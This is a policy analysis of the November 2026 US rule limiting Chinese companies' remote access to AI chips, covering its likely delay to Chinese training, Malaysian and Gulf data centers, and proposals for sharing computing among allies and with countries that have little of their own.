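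Chinese developers were already short of computing before the November rule. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after releasing its K3 model in July and limited usage in October. DeepSeek has restricted use of its chatbot since mid-November in order to free up chips for training, but it relies less on foreign data centers than Moonshot, so the rule may have little to do with those restrictions.

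### Why the largest training runs suffer most

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that limits on remote access will mainly hurt pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Pre-training needs one large cluster, which a developer can't easily replace with small leases that stay under the rule's threshold. DePue estimated that training Kimi K3 took two to three months on thousands of Blackwell chips. If it used 3,000 chips for 75 days, the same work would take about 22 months on the 333 B200s that a data center may rent out without a license.

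Post-training, which refines how the model performs particular tasks, is easier to spread across separate groups of chips, including weaker ones such as the H20, because much of it is inference. It also benefits more from distillation, so Chan expects the American defenses against distillation to hurt sooner, by slowing the updates that developers release between flagship models. Zhipu still released one such update, GLM-5.4, in late November by building on an existing model with 750 billion weights.

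The two stages differ only in degree. Somala argued in *Ban the H20* that models that reason at length before answering have made inference an important source of progress, because developers train the next model on their output. A company that does this on a large scale also needs a lot of computing after pre-training, and the rule's threshold is low enough to affect such a company.

### Six months of lead

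ChinaTalk estimates that the rule gives the United States about six months of lead over China. Its model measures this lead by how much later Chinese companies reach a given amount of computing power under the rule than they would have without it. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, as does ChinaTalk's November estimate of China's frontier computing.

The most important input is effective reach, ChinaTalk's term for the share of China's rented computing that the rule stops. Uncertainty about this share accounts for about half the spread in the results. By the end of 2028, each additional 10 percentage points of reach delays China by a little more than a month, so a six-month delay would require the rule to stop somewhat more than half of the rented computing.

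Reach depends on how much rented computing the rule legally covers, how many licenses BIS approves, and how much renting continues illegally through intermediaries. Suppose the rule covers 95 percent of the rented computing, BIS approves a fifth of that, and a quarter of the remainder continues under false names. Reach would be 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 57 percent, which gives the delay of roughly six months. If BIS approved half instead, reach would fall to 36 percent and the delay to about four months.

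A rough calculation gives an effect of similar size. Rented chips make up about a third of the computing China can use for frontier training. If China lost them, its remaining computing would have to grow by half to make up the loss. That would take seven or eight months if China's computing nearly doubles in a year, as the Institute for Progress forecast for 2027. ChinaTalk's figures imply a longer delay of more than ten months at the rule's full reach, presumably because Chinese companies would otherwise have rented a growing share of their computing.

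The exception for recommender systems could limit the rule's reach, and ByteDance might try to use it for its computing in Johor. ChinaTalk notes that BIS alone decides how to interpret the exception and verify that companies comply. If BIS interprets it broadly, much of the computing in Johor could fall outside the rule.

ChinaTalk also cautions that a six-month gap in computing does not mean an equal gap in capability. Developers who are behind can copy what already works, distill better models, or benefit from stolen weights. But they would still need chips to serve those models to many users.

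The capability gap was widening before the rule could have had much effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier, and suggests the gap could grow to nine months. Part of the recent change comes from new American models and a revised scoring method at Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models. A wider gap in early 2027 would therefore not by itself show that the rule works.

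### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares the computing installed in the United States with all the computing available to Chinese companies. In its first scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent from the large American cloud providers. In the second, his administration and Congress strictly enforce the controls on renting and smuggling and withdraw the licenses for H200 sales to China.

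| Scenario | US computing as a multiple of China's, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealmaking | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement raises the 2027 computing gap from sixfold to twelvefold, but the rule on remote access could produce only part of that increase. The Institute for Progress expected China to rent 32 percent of its computing in 2027. Removing all of that rented computing would widen the gap to about ninefold. The rest of the increase would have to come from stopping smuggling and H200 sales.

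By 2030, Chinese chip production matters at least as much as American policy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other critics argue that controls push China to build its own chips faster. If they are right, strict enforcement could itself cause the fast growth in the last column. The United States would then have the same fivefold lead as under dealmaking with slow growth, though its lead would have been larger in the meantime.

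The value of that temporary lead depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. A large lead in 2027 could justify a smaller one in 2030 if self-improvement soon gives the leading country a lasting advantage, but the later years matter more if its effects are gradual. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between the two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influences on the White House will keep the United States from committing to either.

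### What could replace the rented chips

Huawei is the obvious candidate to replace the rented chips, but it cannot do so quickly. If its latest chips match the older Ascend 910C, the 750,000 it planned to make in 2026 would have the computing power of about 580,000 Nvidia H100s, roughly half of what China rents. Huawei's large data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in Hindustan Times. Two new Huawei chips are due in 2027, but they will still trail Nvidia's best, according to Huawei's and Nvidia's specifications.

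It is also unknown whether Chinese systems can reliably sustain large training runs at close to Western performance. The consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out. DeepSeek's V5 will be an early test if the company completes it mainly on Huawei chips. Chan told Lin that developers who have already adapted to Chinese hardware will have a head start, and that the shift could eventually make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

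The rule helps Huawei find buyers. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, says in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) that Chinese chipmakers now have the whole Chinese market. But Huawei's main constraint is production. It can already sell more chips than it makes, and American controls on chipmaking equipment limit how fast it can increase output.

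Distillation can replace some of the experiments and data that a developer would otherwise need computing power to produce. Anthropic said in September that it had found nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. Moonshot has denied that K3 owes its performance to distillation. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to use. But a distilled model still needs a base model, so distillation helps less with a new flagship.

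Smuggling becomes more attractive when renting is harder. Chinese companies have already built several large clusters in China with smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, though insiders say these fall far short of demand. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, predicts in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that smugglers will move from Malaysia to countries not on the new list, such as Nepal or Bhutan. He wants the US government to have at least a record of every purchase worth hundreds of millions of dollars, wherever the buyer is.

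McGuire thinks data centers inside the United States are the bigger gap, and expects Chinese companies to move their work from Johor to Northern Virginia until BIS closes it. He says BIS could do that immediately, which seems optimistic because it has little authority over rentals where no chip crosses a border. American cloud providers may not welcome these customers anyway, because they need the US government's goodwill, as Oracle's reported cancellation of Tencent's lease suggests.

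### Chinese models on American chips

Even if the rule were fully enforced, Chinese models would still run on American chips around the world, because any company can sell access to an open-weight model from its own servers. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2026) count at least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model.

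The rule generally doesn't affect foreign providers that run Chinese models for non-Chinese customers, because it covers computing provided to or for a Chinese company. When an American provider runs DeepSeek's model for a Brazilian bank, the bank gets the computing. If DeepSeek rented the same servers to sell its own service to the bank, DeepSeek would be the provider's customer and the threshold would apply. The rule therefore gives Chinese developers a reason to keep their own scarce chips for training and let foreign companies serve their overseas users.

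Bresnick and his coauthors see a contradiction in American policy, since exporting more chips and data centers also helps Chinese models spread. But American companies earn money from hosting these models, and a ban on hosting would be hard to enforce because anyone can copy the weights.

Beijing may restrict the practice before Washington does. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them related to AI, to its list of controlled exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must already register certain exports of these technologies, including licensing them abroad, while the ministry considers comments. It is less clear what counts as exporting an AI model, which matters a great deal to developers that publish their model weights.

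### Malaysia and the other host countries

Malaysia has the most at stake. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Sources disagree about how much of this depends on Chinese tenants. Industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance leases about 90 percent of Johor's computing capacity. A source familiar with DayOne said TikTok accounts for less than 40 percent of that company's booked capacity and uses ordinary processors there rather than AI chips. The two figures measure different things but are still hard to reconcile. One former project manager thinks up to half of Southeast Asia's signed future capacity may never be built, while a Johor state official doesn't expect widespread cancellations.

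The Malaysian government chose to cooperate. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to follow the American rules or leave, and said he would ask Washington whether the rules cover services to third parties. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that the government will inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements. After the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List in late November, Malaysia told operators not to host or serve them. Cooperating benefits Malaysia directly, because BIS considers a country's own controls when it decides on licenses for chips going there.

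Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship American AI chips, but The Sun Malaysia's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres* notes that this doesn't affect chips that stay in the country. On November 12, 2026, days before the American rule, Johari announced that data centers would have to disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and AI chip imports, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). He later limited the chip disclosures to chips under US export controls.

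These disclosures are more useful for catching smugglers than for identifying tenants. Johari said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that his ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers but was gathering them. Many operators have signed confidentiality agreements, and those that provide only a building and electricity may not know who uses the chips. The digital ministry expects to bring its data center bill to parliament in 2027, so the law is unlikely to help BIS before the February deadline.

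Electricity records can't prove how many chips a site has, either. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, and that neither necessarily draws its full rating. Ten megawatts of rated chip power could mean about 14,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s, and the B200s would have about 60 percent more computing power. Inspectors would have to visit and record serial numbers to check the count, and Johari did not say whether the law would provide for that.

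Singapore has focused on false paperwork. Global News reports that its government confirmed it had investigated whether Megaspeed misdeclared servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Former Malaysian deputy trade minister Ong Kian Ming wants Southeast Asian countries to negotiate with Washington together, which would also give Indonesia and Thailand more bargaining power. Brazil is the outlier on the American list, and McGuire presumes that BIS included it because of the large data centers being built there for ByteDance and others.

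### Beijing's answer and Washington's dispute

China's foreign ministry accused the United States of economic coercion and said China would take the measures needed to protect its interests. Beijing's control of rare earths gives it a strong threat, which it used in 2025. But it may have reasons to hold back, since its current five-year plan emphasizes homegrown technology and the rule pushes reluctant Chinese companies toward domestic chips.

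Trump's commitment to the rule is uncertain. He left to meet Chinese leader Xi Jinping on the day BIS released it, and spoke that day mainly about a dispute inside his cabinet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. According to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*, Bessent said the Pentagon, the State Department and others had for months supported putting the company on the Entity List. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a clash with China, and said he understood both sides.

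The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, but BIS, part of Lutnick's Commerce Department, has to enforce it. Julian Gewirtz, another former National Security Council official, reads the unusual credit to other agencies as a sign that the administration knows the Commerce Department has little credibility. Huang resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and ChinaTalk writes that Trump then successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule. BIS did issue further guidance on December 1, so Trump had not dropped the rule immediately after the meeting with Xi.

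BIS expects the rule to add about a hundred license applications a year. That estimate looks low, because Malaysia alone has 55 data centers in operation, and in the five listed countries even a single server of advanced chips needs a license unless the buyer is American. Existing operators also have to apply at about the same time, before the February deadline. ChinaTalk says that BIS has become much slower at processing licenses in recent years, and the rule lists no factors for its staff to use in deciding these cases.

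A staff shortage at BIS would hurt companies that follow the rule and help those that evade it. An operator that applies for a license and waits for months can't serve its Chinese tenant after the deadline, so slow licensing makes the rule stricter. An operator that hides its tenant is less likely to be caught, because BIS has fewer people looking. The rule partly compensates by making sellers ask about tenants. Nvidia and a few server makers supply most of these data centers, so their caution can stop new shipments without much work by BIS, though it doesn't affect chips that are already installed.

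### What to look for by mid-2027

The February deadline will provide the first real evidence of the rule's effect. If BIS refuses most applications and Chinese tenants leave Johor, ChinaTalk's assumption that the rule stops more than half of rented computing will look reasonable. BIS may not publish its decisions, but share prospectuses have already identified some tenants. If a new DayOne filing still shows most of its revenue coming from one video company, that would suggest the rule has failed to restrict its largest target, unless the company really does use the site for recommendations and ordinary processing.

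Model releases will be harder to interpret. Most models released in early 2027 will have been trained before the deadline. A mid-2027 release of Kimi K4 would fit the forecast of a complete cutoff, but the defenses against distillation could also explain the delay. DePue's method might help distinguish these explanations. If models whose training began after February still show traces of Blackwell chips, their developers have kept some access, whether through licensed leases, American data centers or smuggling. If DeepSeek's V5 performs close to the American frontier and was trained mainly on Huawei chips, the rule will have come late for at least one important developer.

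Trade statistics and rental prices can show where the chips go. Bloomberg has reported spare computing capacity in Southeast Asia since the rule. If that capacity stays unused, or if American and local companies take it over, the rule is working as intended. If newly registered firms with untraceable owners rent it, or if server imports suddenly rise in countries with few data centers, Chinese companies have probably found a way around the rule. A large penalty against an operator or supplier would also change how other companies weigh the risk of ignoring the rule, which they can only guess at until BIS imposes one.

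## Proposals to share computing among allies

The United States wants friendly countries to rely on American AI computing, even as it limits what Chinese companies can rent. It can allow chips to be exported to a partner country, or keep them at home and give the partner remote access. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) propose that allied democracies build data centers on one another's soil. They think the United States will struggle to build enough at home because its grids are short of capacity and local opposition is growing. They also think it would be a mistake to make up the shortfall mainly in the Persian Gulf.

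### The cost of building slowly

The proposal is based on a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems, which contain B200 chips. The model adds up twelve years of income and costs, adds an estimate of what the business would be worth afterwards, and discounts future money by about 6 percent a year. The result for a site in the United States is about $10 billion. The table shows Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimates of how much various changes would reduce this value.

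| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| 12-month delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| 6-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million |

On these figures, a company should accept double the usual electricity price if that gets its data center running a year earlier. Most of the cost of delay comes from discounting. Delaying $10 billion by one year at a 6 percent discount rate reduces its present value to about $9.43 billion (10 ÷ 1.06), a loss of roughly $570 million.

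A less valuable data center would lose less from a delay, but its electricity bill would stay the same. In the model, 5 percent more revenue raises the data center's value by about 8.5 percent. If lower revenue reduces the value at the same rate, a drop of only 11 percent would make a doubled electricity price as costly as a year's delay. The model assumes an initial price of $10 per chip-hour, just below the cheapest advertised on-demand price, but Datasection's 2025 filing listed a B200 at $3.09 on a three-year contract. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that their revenue estimates are much less certain than their cost estimates, but that this has little effect on how countries compare. They may be right about the comparison, but the claim that speed outweighs everything else is less certain than it appears from the table.

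The researchers estimate that getting from project approval to the first running chips takes 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. The estimates are judgments based on past and announced projects, and individual sites vary a lot. OpenAI powered up the first phase of its Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months.

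The UAE ranks first among the ten countries in the model, with a value 3.5 percent above that of the United States, and Germany ranks last. The order changes easily, and a one-year delay would drop the United States from second to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

The main estimates do not account for the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. If the war delays construction in the UAE by six months, adds 10 percent to building costs and requires insurance costing 0.5 percent of the investment each year, the UAE falls 1.7 percent behind the United States. With a one-year delay, 20 percent higher building costs and 1 percent insurance, it falls 7.8 percent behind. Even this may be too optimistic, because the paper also cites an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose to 5 percent of the amount covered. An owner could insure only part of the investment but would bear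 the rest of the risk.

### What members would give and receive

Carnegie's coalition would be a "loose network" without a formal institution. Canada could contribute hydroelectric power, northern Europe a cool climate and wind power, and Australia solar power. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's main fund, could help pay. Japan and the Netherlands already make essential chipmaking equipment. In return, members would get construction work, tax revenue and more say in how governments regulate AI. The United States, which can't build capacity quickly enough at home, would get it in countries it considers dependable.

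Under the proposal, companies would decide where to build and whom to serve, without quotas. Governments would remove obstacles, for example by speeding up reviews of one another's investments and accepting one another's safety tests. In a stronger version, American export rules would favor coalition members, much as the Diffusion Rule's tiers favored some allies, but the allies would help negotiate the terms. Members would also follow common security standards for data centers, though the proposal does not specify those standards.

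Without quotas, a country could host a large data center and still have little computing for its own users. If an American company built in Finland and sold all the capacity to American AI developers, Finland would get taxes and some jobs but no computing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that a host country doesn't automatically control the models foreigners train there, but they expect it to have influence because it can tax, inspect and regulate the site. They compare a group of host countries to OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, and suggest that a credible threat to take a single-digit share of the world's computing offline could impose real costs.

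In their own model, a coalition of democracies also wouldn't form by itself, because the most profitable location, at least before the war, is an autocracy.

### The Gulf campuses

In May 2025, President Trump and the UAE's leaders announced a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first part is a 1-gigawatt project called Stargate UAE. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, is paying for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data center, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. The United States authorized exports of Nvidia chips to G42 in November 2025, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). The authorization suggests G42 will own at least some of the chips.

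The first phase will draw 200 megawatts. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that a server with 72 of the planned GB300 chips uses about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 200 megawatts would power about 1,430 servers, or 103,000 chips. Even if each chip counted only as a B200, the total would be 3.7 billion TPP, nearly five times the UAE's three-year allocation under the Diffusion Rule.

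The developers planned to finish this phase in the third quarter of 2026. In late October, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reported that the phase was still due that year but that progress was unclear. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes the phase as almost finished and quotes an executive at a state-owned AI company who says work "never stopped" during the war.

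The rest of the campus may be quite different from the original plan. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, and Iran's military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the UAE is replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites.

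According to EnterpriseAM, OpenAI says that Stargate UAE could serve users within 2,000 miles, potentially reaching half the world's population. This describes the network's range and is not a promise by OpenAI to give anyone a share of the computing. The UAE was to get nationwide access to ChatGPT. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the country's state oil company, ADNOC, also agreed in November 2026 to use OpenAI's models to plan production.

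In June 2025, a month after Trump's visit, American officials had still not decided what security conditions they would require before exporting the chips or how they would enforce the agreement, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. The November 2026 rule also requires a license for chips going to the UAE unless everyone in the deal has prior approval. Holland & Knight notes that the rule abolished validated end-user status for data centers. The limit on renting to Chinese companies also applies.

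Trump also announced an agreement with Saudi Arabia in May 2025, and American technology companies have joined projects there. In July 2025, CNAS (2025) advised the US government to keep working with both Gulf countries on secure data centers, but with safeguards to prevent either from overtaking the United States in AI computing.

### The export program and Pax Silica

The American SI Exports Program promotes complete AI systems to foreign governments and companies. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence," the Trump administration's term for AI. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM. Each consortium offers a full package of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications, according to *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A second route opened on November 30 for groups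 that form for a single deal and supply only what that deal requires.

A selected consortium gets help with marketing and financing, and priority handling of its export licenses, but it does not get a contract, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Priority handling shortens the wait for a license, but the consortium still needs one. For example, it needs BIS's approval under the November 2026 rule to sell chips to a Malaysian company.

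Deals can differ in who owns and runs the chips. *America's AI Exports Program*, a set of recommendations from the Institute for Progress, advises the U.S. government to favor cloud services run by American companies when the customer is not a close ally. It argues that these services are usually faster to set up and more secure than sales of hardware alone, and that customers are more likely to stay with them. Customers might reasonably see the last point as a drawback.

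Two of the Carnegie researchers, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), doubt that the program changes much. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, they warn that the government could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. They want the government to use the program as a tool of foreign policy.

Pax Silica is a US-led agreement to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and chips to data centers. It doesn't own or distribute chips. The first signatories, in December 2025, were the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom, Israel and Singapore, according to Particle News' *US and partners sign Pax Silica to build trusted AI supply chains*. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* calls the agreement more transactional than the Biden administration's policies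 and says at least three members have promised funding. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* reports that the State Department launched a program under Pax Silica in August 2026 to speed up trade in AI goods with allies.

Gulf News' *Pax Silica* (2026) says that members get preferred access to advanced chips and frontier AI. The November 2026 rule casts doubt on how much that preference is worth, because it introduced new license requirements for chips going to two members, Singapore (a founding member) and the UAE. BIS may still approve their applications more readily.

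Howell (2026), in *Pax Silica*, argues from the left that the initiative is a means of making its members vassals of the United States, and that including Qatar and the UAE contradicts its description as an alliance of democracies. The second objection is a fair criticism of the label. But who runs the data centers and who can switch them off affects whether members become dependent on the United States more than the label does.

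### Sending chips or granting access

Sharing can take three forms. The partner can own and run the chips itself, an American company can run them in the partner's country, or the partner can rent chips in the United States. Stargate UAE mostly fits the second form.

| | Partner runs chips at home | American company runs chips in the partner's country | Partner rents chips in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
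| Withdrawal | Washington can stop new shipments but can't recall chips | Operator can cut off users, but the host can obstruct the operator | Provider can cut off users at once |
| Visibility of use | Washington relies on reports and inspections | Operator has billing and technical records | Provider has the same records, under US law |
| Theft of American model weights | Possible if the partner receives the weights | Possible at the site | Harder, but possible |
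| Physical attack | Depends on the region | Depends on the region | Less exposure to foreign wars, more concentration |
| Electricity | Partner's grid | Partner's grid | US grid |
| Jobs and taxes | Mostly the partner's | Construction work and some taxes for the partner | Mostly in the United States |
| Partner's independence | Greatest, but it still needs new chips and models | Limited | Least |

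Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) sets out the risks from an American perspective. The paper opens a nine-month project and does not yet estimate how likely each risk is. Google's philanthropic arm funds the project, and Google has a commercial interest in where governments let it build.

Foreign intelligence services or insiders could steal model weights or sabotage a site. This can happen anywhere, but Lawfare notes that American regulators can set security standards for data centers at home and have few tools to do so abroad. Companies often share a building with other tenants, and a frontier developer in Kuala Lumpur may not know who they are.

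A foreign data center is also subject to its host country's laws, and even a close ally might order an American company to hand over data or change how it operates. If many important data centers end up in one country, that country could use them to pressure the US government in an unrelated dispute, and moving them elsewhere would be slow and expensive. The Carnegie researchers offer allies this same influence as a reason to join their coalition, so the two papers disagree less about the facts than about which countries should have that influence.

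Physical attack is the hardest of these risks to reduce by agreement, because no promise from the host government can rule it out. The Iranian strikes caused structural damage and cut off power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Operators can reinforce buildings, put equipment underground and jam drones, but Brookings doubts that these measures would reliably stop sustained attacks by swarms of cheap drones. An attacker can also disable a site by hitting its transformers or cooling equipment.

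Host countries benefit from data centers, but unevenly. More than 5,000 people were working on the first phase of Stargate UAE in late 2025, but data centers employ relatively few people once they are running. Governments can also give away much of the tax revenue. Carnegie estimates that India's twenty-year tax holiday could save a qualifying 100-megawatt data center more than $500 million.

The need for electricity is the strongest practical argument for building data centers abroad. Epoch AI expects AI data centers to use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, according to Carnegie's paper, while the whole US grid has a capacity of about 1,250 gigawatts and is growing slowly. Electricity is also limited in the Gulf, where a 5-gigawatt campus running constantly would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, more than 5 percent of all the electricity the Gulf states generated in 2023.

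### Whether remote access is safer

The case for keeping chips in the United States is strongest when a partner only wants to use a finished American model. The weights stay in the country, the partner receives answers, and the provider can stop serving a customer who misuses the model. The provider lacks this control over a model that the partner trains itself and copies out, though that may be a modest model for the partner's own language or industry that poses little danger.

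American data centers aren't especially secure either. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes research by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that works for the US government. The researchers heard that someone had attacked a leading American company's AI data center and stolen intellectual property. They also heard of an attempted attack on a component at a similar site, which could have shut the site down for months. These accounts are secondhand and don't include company names. In a survey cited in the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), 61 percent of professionals called physical security a leading threat to American data centers, up from 40 percent in 2024.

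Giving allies remote access to computing in the United States protects model weights from a foreign host government, but not from spies within the United States. It also keeps the computing away from drone attacks in the Gulf, while concentrating more of it in a country that already has about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing. An attack on a site in Virginia is much less likely than one in Abu Dhabi, but it would also affect any allies that depended on the site.

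Remote access through an American provider gives the US government a better view of how chips are used than letting a partner run its own chips, which would leave the government relying on what the partner reports. The location of the provider's chips does not affect this advantage, because the provider has the same records of a customer's use whether it runs the chips in Virginia or in Finland.

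The biggest difference is how quickly the provider can withdraw access. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models, the US government ordered it to block all users who weren't American, according to The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that Anthropic suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Users in allied countries lost access too, because the order was not limited to rivals such as China.

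The episode shows that remote access is a safe way for the United States to share computing, because it could stop the sharing almost at once. That same ability gives a hospital or an army abroad a reason not to rely on the computing. If enough allies decide not to rely on it, they will spend money on weaker systems that they control, and the United States will have less influence over how they use AI. Remote access therefore remains safer for the provider over a longer period only if recipients trust it enough to keep using it.

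A European company with 10,000 of its own B200 chips in Europe would still have lost access to Mythos 5 in June, because it didn't have the model's weights. It could have used the chips to run an open-weight model and keep working, with some loss of quality.

### Guarantees against withdrawal

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, collects proposals for Europe to provide American companies with sites and electricity for computing. In exchange, Europe would get a reserved share of the computing, assured access to frontier models, or both.

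Even a small share could be useful. At two kilowatts per chip, a 100-megawatt data center holds about 50,000 Blackwell chips. A fifth would be 10,000, more than twice as many as DePue estimated for the largest Chinese training cluster he priced. A share of a data center on European soil would also be easier to defend than one in Virginia, because a European court could order the operator to honor the contract. But if Washington ordered the operator to stop providing access, the operator would have to break either US or European law. The contract would need to specify what happens in that case and cover models separately from chips.

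It is unclear whether Europe has enough to offer. It hosts about 5 percent of the world's AI computing, and the most ambitious proposals call for 15 percent within a few years. The Future Society equates that share to more than 50 gigawatts, which implies a world total of over 330 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects a world total of at least 100 gigawatts in 2030, so Europe may be able to reach 15 percent with less than 50 gigawatts. The Future Society takes no position on whether hosting would give Europe bargaining power. European governments would have to act together, and foreign companies would still supply the chips and the best models.

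A treaty could make withdrawal slower and less arbitrary. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* notes that countries are already looking for legal arrangements that would assure their access. An agreement might limit the grounds for cutting off an ally, require several months' notice, and let existing users finish their work. The United States would probably insist on a national security exception, as governments usually do in trade agreements, and that exception would protect export control measures like the June order. A notice period may be more realistic than a ban on withdrawal, because it gives the recipient time to move its work without forcing Washington to accept a danger indefinitely.

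Joint ownership would give the partner a share of the profits and perhaps a vote on who uses the computing. France and the UAE are planning a data center venture worth more than $30 billion, with money from the Emirati investment fund MGX. But owning part of a site doesn't determine who controls it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, reviewed 775 data centers outside the United States and concluded that building locally does not guarantee sovereignty if foreigners run the site. American export rules also continue to apply to exported chips whoever owns them, so even a majority owner might need a license to change how it uses them.

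A partner can protect itself more cheaply by renting most of its computing and keeping a reserve at home for essential services. At the price Datasection paid for its servers, a reserve of 1,000 B200s would cost about $54 million, plus the building and electricity. If foreign access stopped, the reserve could run open-weight models for hospitals or the military. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which may make an American ally uncomfortable, but nobody can withdraw weights the ally has already downloaded.

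## Proposals for countries with little computing of their own

Most countries have no public cloud with AI chips on their territory. A university or startup there can rent computing abroad, but another government has authority over the machines and usually over the company that runs them. Proposals to help such countries range from donated computing time to shared regional supercomputers. How much these would help depends partly on where the chips are now and partly on who can switch them off.

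### Counting clouds with AI chips

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first map of public cloud computing for AI in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. In October 2023 they listed every "cloud region" of six large providers: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. A cloud region is a group of linked data centers in one area, and customers choose a region when renting. They found 187 regions in 39 countries and territories, but only 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered the Nvidia chips they were looking for. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States had 22, almost as many together as all other countries combined.

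Seventeen of the 30 countries offered the A100 or H100, then the best chips for training large models. The researchers call these countries the "Compute North." The other 13, the "Compute South," had only the V100, a 2017 chip more useful for running finished models. All remaining countries form the "Compute Desert." These groups don't match the usual division between rich and poor countries. India was in the North, while Switzerland and Taiwan were in the South. The OECD paper *The geography of AI compute* counted 17 of the OECD's 38 mostly rich members as hosting public AI computing. The other 21, including Norway, Poland and Spain, hosted none.

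A later Oxford count found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training. The increase since the 2023 census is hard to interpret because the researchers added three European providers. Brazil was the only South American country on the new list, although the earlier census had also found V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru. South Africa was the only African country on either list.

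Both counts record which chips a region offers but not how many. A region with eight H100s counts the same as one with 8,000, and providers keep the numbers confidential. The experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed generally thought that American regions had more chips of each type, so the real gap is probably wider than the map shows. Quach and Huang (2026), of the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, estimate in *AI-as-a-Service* that the United States has 98 percent of the computing at the largest AI campuses, based on Epoch AI's data.

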